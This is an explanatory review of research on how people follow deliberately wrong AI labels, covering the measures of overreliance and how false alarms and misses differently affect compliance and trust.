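# Blind trust in AI systems: how people respond to deliberately wrong AI labels, and whether false positives or false negatives matter more

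## What it means to follow a wrong AI label

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems label items, such as marking a tissue scan "positive" or a news post "fake". A person usually makes the final decision and is expected to catch the system's mistakes. Overreliance occurs when that person follows a wrong label but would have done better alone. Psychologists study overreliance by including planted errors, which are labels they know to be wrong, and counting how many of them participants adopt.

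Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran such a test with a made-up disease, Lindsay Syndrome. In one trial, a volunteer sees a square of 2,500 coloured cells that represents a patient's tissue sample. The volunteer has learned one rule, which is that a patient has the disease if the sample has more dark cells than light ones. In this sample, 40% of the cells are dark and 60% are light, so the right answer is "negative". An orange label above the sample reads "POSITIVE +", and the volunteer takes it to be the advice of a diagnostic AI. The volunteer then has to classify the sample as positive or negative.

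The experimenters simulated the AI by writing its outputs in advance. Of its 60 labels, 50 were right. The ten wrong ones all fell on samples with this 40/60 mix, and none came in the first ten trials, so that volunteers had time to gain some confidence in the system. A second group judged the same samples without labels. In the first of three experiments, the unaided group misjudged an average of 0.69 of the ten samples that the AI mislabeled, and the group with labels misjudged 2.21, so the wrong labels roughly tripled the errors. But the average volunteer still rejected almost eight of the ten wrong labels, which doesn't fit well with the view that people trust AI blindly.

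### Why researchers plant the errors

A good AI system makes too few mistakes for researchers to estimate how often a person goes along with them just by watching that person use it. If two labels in a hundred are wrong, someone who works through 60 images will see only about one wrong label.

The bigger problem is that real classifier errors tend to fall on blurred, unusual or borderline items, which people also tend to get wrong. Suppose a detection system and a radiologist both miss the same faint tumour. The case record would look the same whether the radiologist deferred to the system or would have missed the tumour anyway.

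Experimenters who plant wrong labels can put them on items that people classify well alone, so the labelling errors need not fall on difficult items. The unaided group shows how well people classify the items without labels. The coloured cells provide a further check. Samples with 60% dark cells were labelled correctly and are as hard to judge as samples with 40%. Volunteers with labels misjudged about 1% of the correctly labelled samples, and difficulty cannot explain the gap in errors between the two kinds of sample.

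*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) applied the same logic more strictly, but its users were language models checking computer code for security holes. The study compared each false note about the code with a true note about the same operation, so any difference in the verdicts could come only from whether the note was true. This design is a good standard for studies of people, although the results are not evidence about people.

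In the tissue task, one label in six was deliberately wrong, always on the same kind of sample, and anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake. Few working systems fail so often or so visibly. The follow rate from such a test, the share of wrong labels that a participant adopts, is therefore specific to that mix of errors.

### The four outcomes of a yes/no label

A label that can take two values can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. "Positive" means only that the system reports the thing it looks for, whether or not that thing is welcome. An e-mail filter looks for spam:

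| | The message is spam | The message is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **The filter marks it as spam** | True positive: junk goes to the spam folder | False positive (false alarm): a job offer goes to the spam folder |
| **The filter lets it through** | True negative is impossible here; this is a false negative (miss): a scam reaches the inbox | True negative: a friend's letter reaches the inbox |

The same picture can be used to test both false alarms and missed diseases. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) taught some volunteers that mostly dark cells meant disease and others that mostly light cells did. A wrong label on the 40/60 sample therefore read "POSITIVE +" for the first group, a false alarm, and "NEGATIVE –" for the second, a missed disease. Because both groups saw the same cells, any difference in how often they followed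 the wrong label would have to come from the meaning assigned to the colours or from how serious people think each error is.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of letting a system's output settle one's own decision, whether that output is right or wrong. This distinction owes much to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Drawing on social psychology, they argue that beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

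Some researchers define trust as an intention rather than an attitude. In a widely used 1995 definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman call it a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* reconciles the two views by describing the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Under either definition, a questionnaire about trust does not measure what people do with a wrong label.

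In the tissue experiments, volunteers' stated trust in AI was not consistently related to how many wrong labels they followed. In the first two experiments of 2023, volunteers who followed more wrong labels also expressed more trust in medical AI, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.49. In the third, the correlation was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, yet volunteers adopted 37% of the wrong labels while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute asked about trust only after the task, so even the two larger correlations may have arisen because following the labels affected how much trust volunteers reported.

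People can also follow wrong labels even when they know roughly how often the AI errs. In 2026 Vicente and Matute asked volunteers who had received no information about the AI's accuracy to estimate how often it had erred. The volunteers' average estimate was 22%, not far from the true 17%, yet they had misjudged 29% of the samples that carried wrong labels.

### Misuse, disuse and the two errors of automation bias

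Most of this vocabulary is older than current AI and comes from cockpits, ships' bridges and factory control rooms. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground after its automated navigation failed, and paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave these two failures their usual names, misuse for overreliance on automation and disuse for neglecting automation that would have helped. The counterpart of disuse for a single label is underreliance, which means rejecting the system's answer when it is right and your own is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, often because designers had set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger was.

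Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contradicting evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's final report of a research programme for NASA, describes two kinds of error that result from it. An error of commission is following a wrong directive or warning, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. Writers on AI advice have since adopted the terms, sometimes in a narrower sense. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses "commission" only for clinicians who follow wrong advice despite having information against it, which excludes those who never checked.

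Skitka deliberately included both kinds of error in a simplified flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to press. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six real ones and gave six wrong directives. The experimenter had told the aided students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct. On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Of the aided students, 23% obeyed all six.

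The experiment does not establish that false alarms mislead people more than misses do, despite the figures of 3.92 for commissions and 2.44 for omissions. The unaided students provided a baseline for omissions but not for commissions, because they received no directives to follow. The scoring also differed, since Skitka counted an omission only when a student made no response at all. She also notes that the aid's directives always recommended doing something, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or something else. Students may therefore have preferred action to inaction, whatever the source of the recommendation.

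In these settings, false positives tend to lead to errors of commission and false negatives to errors of omission. An alarm is normally a prompt to act, so a person who believes a false alarm will act on it, whereas a miss normally produces no alarm and the person carries on. Human-factors researchers call the response to alarms compliance and the response to silence reliance. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used false drug-safety alerts to provoke errors of commission and missing alerts to provoke errors of omission. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants overlooked 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no software.

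The pairing of false negatives with omission errors fails when a system displays its negatives. A volunteer who adopts a wrong "NEGATIVE –" label has accepted a statement while the evidence against it was on the screen. By Skitka's definition, that is a commission error, although the label is a false negative. One of her questionnaires contains a similar case, in which a driver sees gauges that show an overheating engine, but the car's computer reports no problem, even after the driver asks it to check again. If the computer is wrong and the driver keeps going because of its report, the driver has acted on false information rather than missed a problem because no alert appeared. An experiment that compares "POSITIVE" and "NEGATIVE" labels therefore compares two kinds of commission error, and it leaves open whether people are worse at noticing what a system has missed when it displays nothing.

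A false positive doesn't always lead to action either. In the e-mail example, a reader who accepts a false positive does nothing and leaves the job offer in the spam folder, while a reader who accepts a false negative may open the scam and pay. A general preference for action would therefore make people follow false alarms in a cockpit but reject them in their e-mail.

### What "blind" would have to mean

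Taken literally, blind trust means following the AI without looking at the evidence. A person who does this cannot tell an absurd error from a subtle one and will adopt both equally often. Researchers can test for that pattern, and they can also record whether people open or look at the evidence at all. In the tissue task, someone who never looked would have adopted all ten wrong labels, but volunteers in the first experiment adopted 2.21 on average. The standard deviation was 3.17, so some volunteers must have followed more than half of the wrong labels, and a minority may have followed blindly. In the second experiment, 58% of the volunteers with labels said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's advice, as did 81% of all volunteers in the third, so these people had looked at the evidence at least some of the time.

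Skitka thought the students in the flight simulator were more likely to have failed to check their gauges than to have read them and chosen the computer anyway. She asked 70 students to imagine that they were pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices and was told every time how reliable both sources were. With both readings in front of them, students showed no general preference for the computer, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), and they mostly went with whichever source was more reliable.

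That is a big inference to draw about a busy simulator from a questionnaire, and another of her results fits poorly with it. If people simply neglect to check, telling them to check should help. But in another simulator study, neither telling students that they must verify every directive nor showing the word "Verify" beside each one reliably reduced commission errors. Training that explained the two errors reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

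A person may also look at the sample and have their judgement changed by the label. The volunteer inspects the cells, reads "POSITIVE +", and comes to think that most of them are dark. An experimenter can detect this by asking for a judgement before and after the label appears, or by removing the label. In the third experiment of 2023, the volunteers who began with the AI misjudged 37% of the 40/60 samples with it and 33% after it was removed. Failure to look at the sample is a poor explanation for the 33%, because by then the volunteers had nothing else to look at. Vicente and Matute suggest that volunteers may have learned a new criterion from the labels, or may have been slow to return to careful inspection.

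Finally, a person may defer because the system is usually right. This can be sensible, and it is not blind in any ordinary sense. In the flight simulator, aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, planted errors included, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. Such deference should rise and fall with the system's track record even when the items stay the same. Whether it improves accuracy depends on how well the person would do alone. In the first tissue experiment, a volunteer who copied every label would have got 50 of the 60 samples right, while unaided volunteers averaged about 59, so copying could have saved them effort but would have made them less accurate.

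## How reliance on a faulty system is measured

Psychologists score planted-error tests in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same person. In an invented example, Nora judges 100 tissue samples as "positive" or "negative". For each sample, she gives a first answer alone, sees the AI label, and then gives a final answer. The AI labels 80 samples correctly, and Nora's first answers are correct for 70.

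| | AI label right (80 samples) | AI label wrong (20 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | 56: she keeps them all | 14: she keeps 7 and switches to the wrong label on 7 |
| **First answer wrong** | 24: she switches to the right label on 18 and keeps 6 | 6: she keeps them all |

Because there are only two possible answers, Nora and the AI disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. This happens on 38 samples, and she switches to the AI's answer on 25 of them. Her final answers are right on 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 samples, which makes her more accurate than she was alone and slightly more accurate than the AI.

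### Following wrong labels

The simplest measure is the follow rate:

Follow rate = wrong labels adopted as the final answer ÷ all wrong labels

Nora's final answers match 13 of the 20 wrong labels, a follow rate of 65%. This overstates the AI's influence on her, because she had already misjudged six of those 13 samples before she saw a label. In a yes/no task, every error on a wrongly labelled sample matches the label, so someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would still have a follow rate of about 50%.

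If an experiment doesn't collect first answers, an unassisted group can supply the baseline, as in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments:

Extra errors = error rate with wrong labels − error rate of the unassisted group on the same items

In their first experiment, this came to 22% − 7%, or 15 percentage points. If Nora's first answers stand in for the unassisted group, her figure is 65% − 30% = 35 points. The measure works for groups, but it can't show which of one volunteer's errors the label caused. It is also a net figure, so if some volunteers distrust the AI and check its labelled samples more carefully, the errors they avoid offset some of the errors the labels cause in others.

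### Switching after a first answer

With first answers on record, researchers can count how often people change their minds:

Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ items on which the first answer and the AI differed

Nora's is 25 ÷ 38, or 66%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as essentially this quantity, the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. It leaves out agreements because nobody can tell whether a person who agreed with the AI relied on it or just thought the same, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out.

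The switch fraction takes no account of whether the AI was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split it into a pair of ratios:

Relative AI reliance = switches to a right label ÷ items with a wrong first answer and a right label

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ items with a right first answer and a wrong label

Nora scores 18 ÷ 24 = 75% on the first ratio and 7 ÷ 14 = 50% on the second. Someone who always followed the AI when it was right and never when it was wrong would score 100% on both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the first ratio and lowered the second, which suggests participants followed the AI more often whether or not it was right.

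A pooled score can hide such a pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that the overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another when explanations were added to AI advice. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who saw only the pooled score might conclude that explanations had helped people catch errors.

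Some tasks ask for a number instead of a category, such as the probability that a patient is ill. Researchers can then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure:

Weight of advice = distance from first to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to the AI's estimate

If Nora first says 30%, the AI says 80% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 20 of the 50 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Yes/no answers allow only these two values, and their average over the disagreements is the switch fraction.

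### Telling wrong labels from right ones

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers have applied it to detecting AI errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use it in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* to score checking tasks in a test of how well people work with AI.

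Treat a wrong label as the signal. Let H be the share of wrong labels that a person rejects and F the share of right labels that the same person rejects. The function z turns each share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Then:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means a person is better at telling wrong labels from right ones, and a positive c means they are reluctant to reject any label. Before she saw the labels, Nora gave first answers that contradicted 70% of the wrong labels and 30% of the right ones, for a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. In her final answers, she rejected 7 of the 20 wrong labels (35%) and 6 of the 80 right ones (7.5%), for a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0.91. Her ability to tell wrong labels from right ones did not change. She became much more willing to accept labels, which raised her accuracy because most of them were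 right.

The same formulas work with the disease as the signal, which helps when comparing false alarms with misses. A volunteer who tends to say "positive" regardless of the AI's answer will agree with many false alarms and few misses. Raw follow rates would make this habit look like a particular susceptibility to false alarms, so a study comparing the two types of error needs an unassisted baseline for each.

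### Trust questionnaires

Many studies ask people how far they trust the system. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then to rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. One group saw only the AI's labels, and the other also saw which words had influenced each label. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40, but relative AI reliance was 29.6% in the first and 38.9% in the second. This difference in behaviour was only just statistically significant, and the trust ratings did not reflect it.

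Questionnaires about reliance itself match behavior somewhat better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for only 18% of the variation between people. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures intended reliance, meaning people's stated willingness to rely on a system for later decisions. This suited its comparison of two interfaces, only one of which used AI.

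In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, partly because people may trust a system highly just for agreeing with them. Twenty of the experiments collected some form of subjective rating. Raees and Papangelis say that the field has mostly used trust measures to judge how people use AI. However, their review included only experiments that measured behaviour, so it leaves out studies that collected trust scores alone.

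### One person, several verdicts

Compare Nora with two imaginary people who give the same first answers. One never changes an answer, and the other copies every label.

| | Never switches | Nora | Copies every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate on wrong labels | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| Extra errors on wrongly labelled samples | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 50% | 0% |
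| Final accuracy | 70% | 81% | 80% |

The person who never switches has the best follow rate but the worst accuracy. Nora looks gullible in the first row but sensible in the last.

Studies define overreliance differently. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten count every adoption of a wrong label as overreliance, which gives 65% for Nora. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which counts only the right answers that a person gave up. Nora gave up seven, or 50% of those she could have lost. The remaining two take what the review calls the dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision. A formula in the review's appendix divides Nora's seven lost answers by all 38 disagreements, which gives 18%. Anyone who compared these percentages across studies could mistake a difference in calculation for a difference between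 people. The appendix also inverts the formula for weight of advice, which would turn Nora's 0.4 into 2.5.

The most common measure in the review was final accuracy, which 16 experiments reported. Accuracy is hard to interpret on its own because a person can score well by copying a good AI. Peh and colleagues use the term "AI floor" for the success rate of the strategy that takes the least effort, such as handing in the AI's own output. Nora's 81% is only one percentage point above the floor of 80%.

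Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured overreliance specifically, and only eight measured underreliance. This is a serious gap, because anything that makes people reject more labels, right or wrong, will reduce overreliance and look like a success. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some remedies reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, including techniques that force people to think before they accept advice. Underreliance can also be the bigger problem. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants who received no explanations gave up 28% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, but they also rejected 70% of its helpful corrections.

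*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance on a smaller scale among expert trivia players, who worked in teams with two AI systems. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of cases. But when one of the two systems agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the share of missed chances rose to 64.5%. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave out trials in which a single AI agrees with a wrong first answer, such as the six in Nora's table, so they would not measure any harm from false reassurance.

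### Design choices that change the result

Which measures a study can use depends mostly on when the label appears. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, at least one version had people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Switching and Schemmer and colleagues' ratios require this first answer. But Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on it, and that many real decisions do not include an independent judgement before the AI's advice arrives. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes "decide first" as a technique researchers use to reduce overreliance. An experiment that collects first answers may therefore find less overreliance than it would if the label appeared with the item, as in the tissue task.

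The share of wrong labels affects the measurement just as much. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier labelled about 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they chose 16 reviews so that half of its labels were wrong, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. People judged about 55% of the reviews correctly on their own, so someone who knew the 86% figure would have had good reason to follow every label. Doing so in the experiment would have earned them 50% on accuracy and zero on relative self-reliance. Including many wrong labels can therefore give people low scores for a policy that would work well at the system's usual accuracy.

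The order of the errors and the feedback people receive affect what they can learn about the system. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression among the conditions that made reliance less appropriate, so people might well reject more correct labels in a study that started with errors than in the tissue experiments, which started with correct labels. Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback on two practice reviews and none afterwards, so participants had little chance to notice that half of the labels were wrong. The trivia players could see how their AI teammates performed each round, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the part of the game when they could consult the AI's answers.

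Payment affects whether participants find checking worth the effort. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct answer, so a participant who went from half right to a perfect score would have earned an extra 96 cents. Copying labels may be sensible for someone who wants to finish quickly. Paying the same for every correct answer also means that a false alarm and a miss reduce earnings equally, although the two errors are rarely equally harmful in a clinic.

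Hard items raise the follow rate because people make more errors, which in a yes/no task always match the wrong labels, and because they have more reason to doubt themselves when the AI disagrees. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites several earlier studies that associate harder tasks with stronger overreliance. Expertise matters for the same reason, yet 20 of the 22 experiments in the review recruited laypeople or online workers. Seven used simulated AI, which lets the experimenter control the errors but may not behave as a real system would.

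### When following a wrong label is reasonable

Perhaps the most serious objection to all these tests is that it is sensible to follow a system more accurate than oneself, even on the items where the system errs. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a person alone is right 70% of the time, and the person can't tell from the items which labels are wrong. Following every label gives 80 right answers in 100, while judging alone gives 70, so the better of these two strategies has a follow rate of 100%. If all errors are equally serious, always following the AI beats judging alone whenever the AI is more accurate on the items in question.

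Occasional overrides don't help if they are guesses. If A is the share of labels that a person accepts and p is the AI's accuracy, Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person who can't tell right labels from wrong ones can expect the following:

Final accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its labels, whether or not they are correct, the person is right 58% of the time, 49% from accepting correct labels and 9% from rejecting wrong ones. Accepting every label would raise this to 70%, a gain of 12 points.

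Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges people by outcomes they couldn't have known. They imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same favourable advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the usual definition calls the same decision appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right, given what the person knew. Someone who is right 60% of the time should, when unsure, defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare item that the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for errors that nobody can detect, but they designed their ratios for systems that make many errors with a recognisable pattern.

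When people can detect some of the errors, the best policy lies between always deferring and never deferring. If Nora's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and she is a good judge of her own certainty, Bayes' theorem implies that she should keep an answer only when she is more certain of it than the AI is accurate. If she is 90% sure and an AI with 80% accuracy disagrees, the chance that she is right falls to 69%, so she should keep her answer. If she is only 75% sure, it falls to 43%, so she should switch. Under signal detection theory, with a d′ of 1.05, Nora would get the most samples right by adopting nearly four-fifths of the wrong labels, which would bring her accuracy close to 82%. By this standard, her follow rate of 65% is too low.

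Guo and colleagues provide a way to calculate how many points a person loses by misjudging when to rely on an AI. Their baseline is the score from always using the AI's answer or always using one's own, whichever is higher. For Nora, it is 80. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers. If the samples contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 94, because Nora and the AI are both wrong about six samples. An ideal decision-maker who had to switch exactly as often as Nora does would score 93. So of the 14 points available above the baseline, she loses one by switching too often and 12 by switching on the wrong samples.

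Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice and the original researchers suspected overreliance. Participants did rely on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would have made little difference, but helping them to recognise doubtful answers might have improved their results. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, a high follow rate is poor evidence of blind trust, because the AI outperformed people so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting the human answers.

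To show that people were wrong to rely on the AI, researchers need to measure how well people do on the same items without help, and show that participants could have recognised the errors from the evidence in front of them. They should tell participants how accurate the AI is, or ask how accurate they believe it is, and the share of planted errors should match any accuracy they state. Asking how certain people are of each first answer would show whether they gave up answers they had good reason to keep. The reward for accuracy also has to be worth the effort of checking.

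The tissue experiments meet some of these conditions. Volunteers working without the AI were more accurate than it was, and those whom Vicente and Matute asked in 2026 knew roughly how often it was wrong. So they had little reason, other than saving effort, to follow a label that plainly didn't match the cells.

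## Why false positives and false negatives may affect people differently

False positives and false negatives may differ in how often people follow the wrong label when it appears, and in how much they lower people's trust in the system and their use of it afterwards. These two effects are easy to confuse, but the kind of error that people follow more often is not necessarily the kind that lowers trust and use more.

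The type of error people follow most often may not be the type that most reduces their trust. Suppose a system wrongly marks a genuine photograph as fake. A user who believes the label has followed a false positive, but she has no reason to trust the system less unless someone corrects her later. A user who can see that the photograph is genuine rejects the label and takes the next one less seriously. Without feedback, people lose trust because of the errors they notice rather than those they follow, so evidence that false positives erode trust doesn't show that people believe them.

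### Compliance and reliance on silence

Most theory about the two errors comes from research on alarms and concerns the errors' later effects. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a visual detection task, similar to controlling a production plant, and a warning indicator to help them. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students had to judge.

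Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions: compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance on silence (not acting when it doesn't). *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) developed the distinction and analysed how a rational person would respond to warnings.

A smoke alarm that has never missed a fire but goes off whenever someone makes toast gives false positives but no false negatives. Its owner should hesitate when it sounds, because the sound is weak evidence of a fire, but can trust its silence. Another alarm might sound only for real fires but miss half of them. These misses are false negatives, so its owner should leave the house as soon as it sounds but take little comfort from its silence.

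In general, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive labels that are right. Reliance on silence should depend only on the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative labels (or silences) that are right. False alarms lower the first value and misses lower the second, so Meyer's analysis predicts that false alarms reduce compliance but not reliance on silence, and that misses reduce reliance on silence but not compliance.

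The loss of compliance is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond slowly to the next one or stop responding. After misses, people can't trust that no alarm means no problem, so they have to keep checking the raw data, which takes attention away from other work.

### False alarms that damage both

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this prediction in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately awkward gauge, whose reading had to stay within a certain range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The reading left the range in half of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had responded correctly.

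One group had no help with the gauge. The others had an automated aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. Students with a faulty aid knew in advance which kind of error it would make.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
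| Ability to detect failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

As Meyer's analysis predicts, misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed most failures still reacted to its true alarms about as fast as students with a perfect aid. Students whose aid gave false alarms were roughly four times slower, though they still agreed with 93% of the true alarms. Dixon and colleagues infer from the delay that these students double-checked the gauge before responding.

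The tracking task produced a result that Meyer's analysis does not predict. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and less than 135 for each of the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, but the gap between the false-alarm group and the perfect-aid group was clear, even in trials without an alarm. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, while misses reduced only reliance on silence.

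However, this group heard an alarm in 72 of its 80 trials, so students who glanced at the gauge during a silence may have been preparing for an alarm that was almost certain to come, rather than doubting the silence. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that preparation should have made responses faster, and they were slower. They also suggest that so many alarms may have disrupted the tracking, or that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole system as error-prone.

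*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) avoids some of these problems. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. Before each grid, the system showed either a red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue, so it was never silent. It made both kinds of error, and feedback after every trial made false alarms and misses equally visible.

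In two of the four groups, 90% of the "no threat" cues were right. Students relied on these cues when 95% of the "threat" cues were also right, but the "no threat" cues had no detectable influence on them when only 75% of the "threat" cues were right. In the other two groups, the accuracy of the "no threat" cues varied in the same way, and this did not detectably change how students responded to "threat" cues. With only 15 students per group, a small effect could easily have gone undetected. All four groups also underused the cues and would have done better by copying them.

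Visibility alone can't easily explain this result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat than of raising a false alarm. If so, anything that lowers their trust in the system might first make them unwilling to accept its reports that there is no threat.

In the gauge experiment, students agreed with 35% of the aid's false alarms but only 5% of its misses. If students without an aid, whose d′ was 3.03, favoured neither answer, they would have made errors on roughly 6% of trials of each kind. So the false alarms misled people, but the misses hardly did. However, this aid missed four failures in five, and its users knew it would miss some, so they had good reason to keep watching the gauge. An aid that missed one failure in 50 might well have made them less watchful.

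### Errors that anyone can see

Madhavan and colleagues (2006) found that misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust when they occurred on items that people found easy. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites this result as a reason to doubt that false alarms are inherently worse. Madhavan and colleagues also found that people distrust a detection system, and underestimate its reliability, when it fails on images that look easy to them.

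When an ordinary alarm goes off falsely, it interrupts people, and they can check at once that nothing is wrong, but they may never find out about a miss. This could explain why false alarms often do more harm to trust. An AI system that labels every item shows both kinds of error, so the difference should shrink if people can judge the items for themselves. The results from the blurred digits are a reason for caution, because false alarms had the wider effect even though feedback revealed both errors.

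### How likely each label is to be right

A positive label and a negative label from the same system can deserve very different amounts of belief, even before a user has seen any errors. Take a diagnostic system that labels 90% of ill patients "positive" (its sensitivity, in the medical sense) and 90% of healthy patients "negative" (its specificity). The chance that a label is right also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. Bayes' theorem gives:

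Positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

For 10,000 patients, this works out as follows:

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive labels that are right | True negatives | False negatives | Negative labels that are right |
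|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 8,910 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 8,100 | 100 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

The label is equally strong evidence in every row. A positive label multiplies the odds of illness by nine (90% ÷ 10%), and a negative label divides them by nine. The rows differ only in the odds before the label is seen. If half of the patients are ill, a positive label raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. If one in a hundred is ill, it raises them from 1:99 to 9:99, a one in twelve chance of illness.

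Laboratory tests often hide this difference because half of their items are positive, as in the experiments with the gauge and the blurred digits. If the system errs equally often on positive and negative items, its two labels are then equally likely to be correct, and a sensible participant would treat them alike. In a clinic with 1% prevalence, the same system's positive labels would be wrong 11 times out of 12 and its negative labels about once in 900. So even if participants follow both labels equally often in the laboratory, that doesn't show that people would, or should, do the same in the clinic.

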